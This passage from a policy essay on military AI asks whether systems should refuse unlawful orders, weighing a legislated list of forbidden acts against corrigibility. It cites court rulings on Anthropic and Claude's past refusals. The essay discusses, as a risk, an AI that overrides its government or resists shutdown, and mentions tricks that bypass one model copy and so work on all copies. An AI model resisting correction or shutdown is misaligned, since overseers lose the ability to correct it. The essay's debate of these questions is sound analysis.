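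Legislators would need the cooperation of the companies that supply the software, and that is getting harder to get in the United States. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that in late 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to handle those requests jointly with it. An AI company with a federal contract that knew of a misuse would have to tell the White House about a senator's question before answering it.

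Even full access does not guarantee action. Both houses of Congress knew about the strikes on alleged drug boats and voted against stopping them.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If obedient machines replace soldiers who might refuse orders, developers could try to design the machines to refuse some orders too. The law already expects soldiers to disobey plainly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

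Someone has to define what is unlawful. If the government decides, the system will accept whatever the government's lawyers approve. The Trump administration considers its strikes on boats lawful, so a system limited to "all lawful uses", as the government defines them, would have carried out the strikes. If the developer decides, an unelected company sets limits on an elected government, which is what Trump accused Anthropic of doing. The best option is probably for legislators to enact a short public list of acts the system must refuse, such as killing prisoners, attacking people who have surrendered and deliberately starving civilians, and to have independent testers confirm before deployment that it refuses them. The list would cover the worst crimes but not killings in free-fire zones, whose defenders claimed that everyone inside was an enemy.

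An AI system also relies only on the information its operators give it, so it will not refuse to target a farmer whom an officer has recorded as a guerrilla. And every copy of a model would probably react to an order the same way, whereas soldiers might react differently from one another. A well-designed refusal would therefore stop a whole army at once, but a trick that got past one copy would work on all of them.

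Making AI refuse its government's orders also conflicts with another aim of safety researchers, who want AI that people can correct, retrain and switch off. They are right to want this because nobody yet knows how to be sure that a powerful system has the values its makers intended. A system that overrides its government whenever it judges an order wrong might also override a right order, or an order to shut down.

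The conflict is smaller if the system may decline a task but may not resist correction. It would then behave like a conscientious objector who refuses to fire but doesn't sabotage the rifle or resist being replaced. This seems the right design for now, because the damage from a mistaken refusal is usually easier to repair than that from a system that resists its operators.

But it does not remove the conflict, because anyone allowed to correct the system may also train the refusals out of it. The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic adds to the pressure to do so. The majority counted Claude's past refusals as evidence of risk, although Anthropic had since fixed the problems, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority also counted it against Anthropic that the company had trained the model and could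 in theory update it, which is true of any developer that can correct its model. On this reasoning, a supplier that wants military contracts should build a system that never refuses and then hand over control of it.

The protection would therefore have to come from rules about who may change the system. A law could require a judge or a legislative committee to approve any change to the list of forbidden acts, and require the system to log every attempted change. Ministers would ask for an exception as soon as a war went badly, and judges might well grant it, since the appeals court gave weight to the fighting when it refused Anthropic's request in April.
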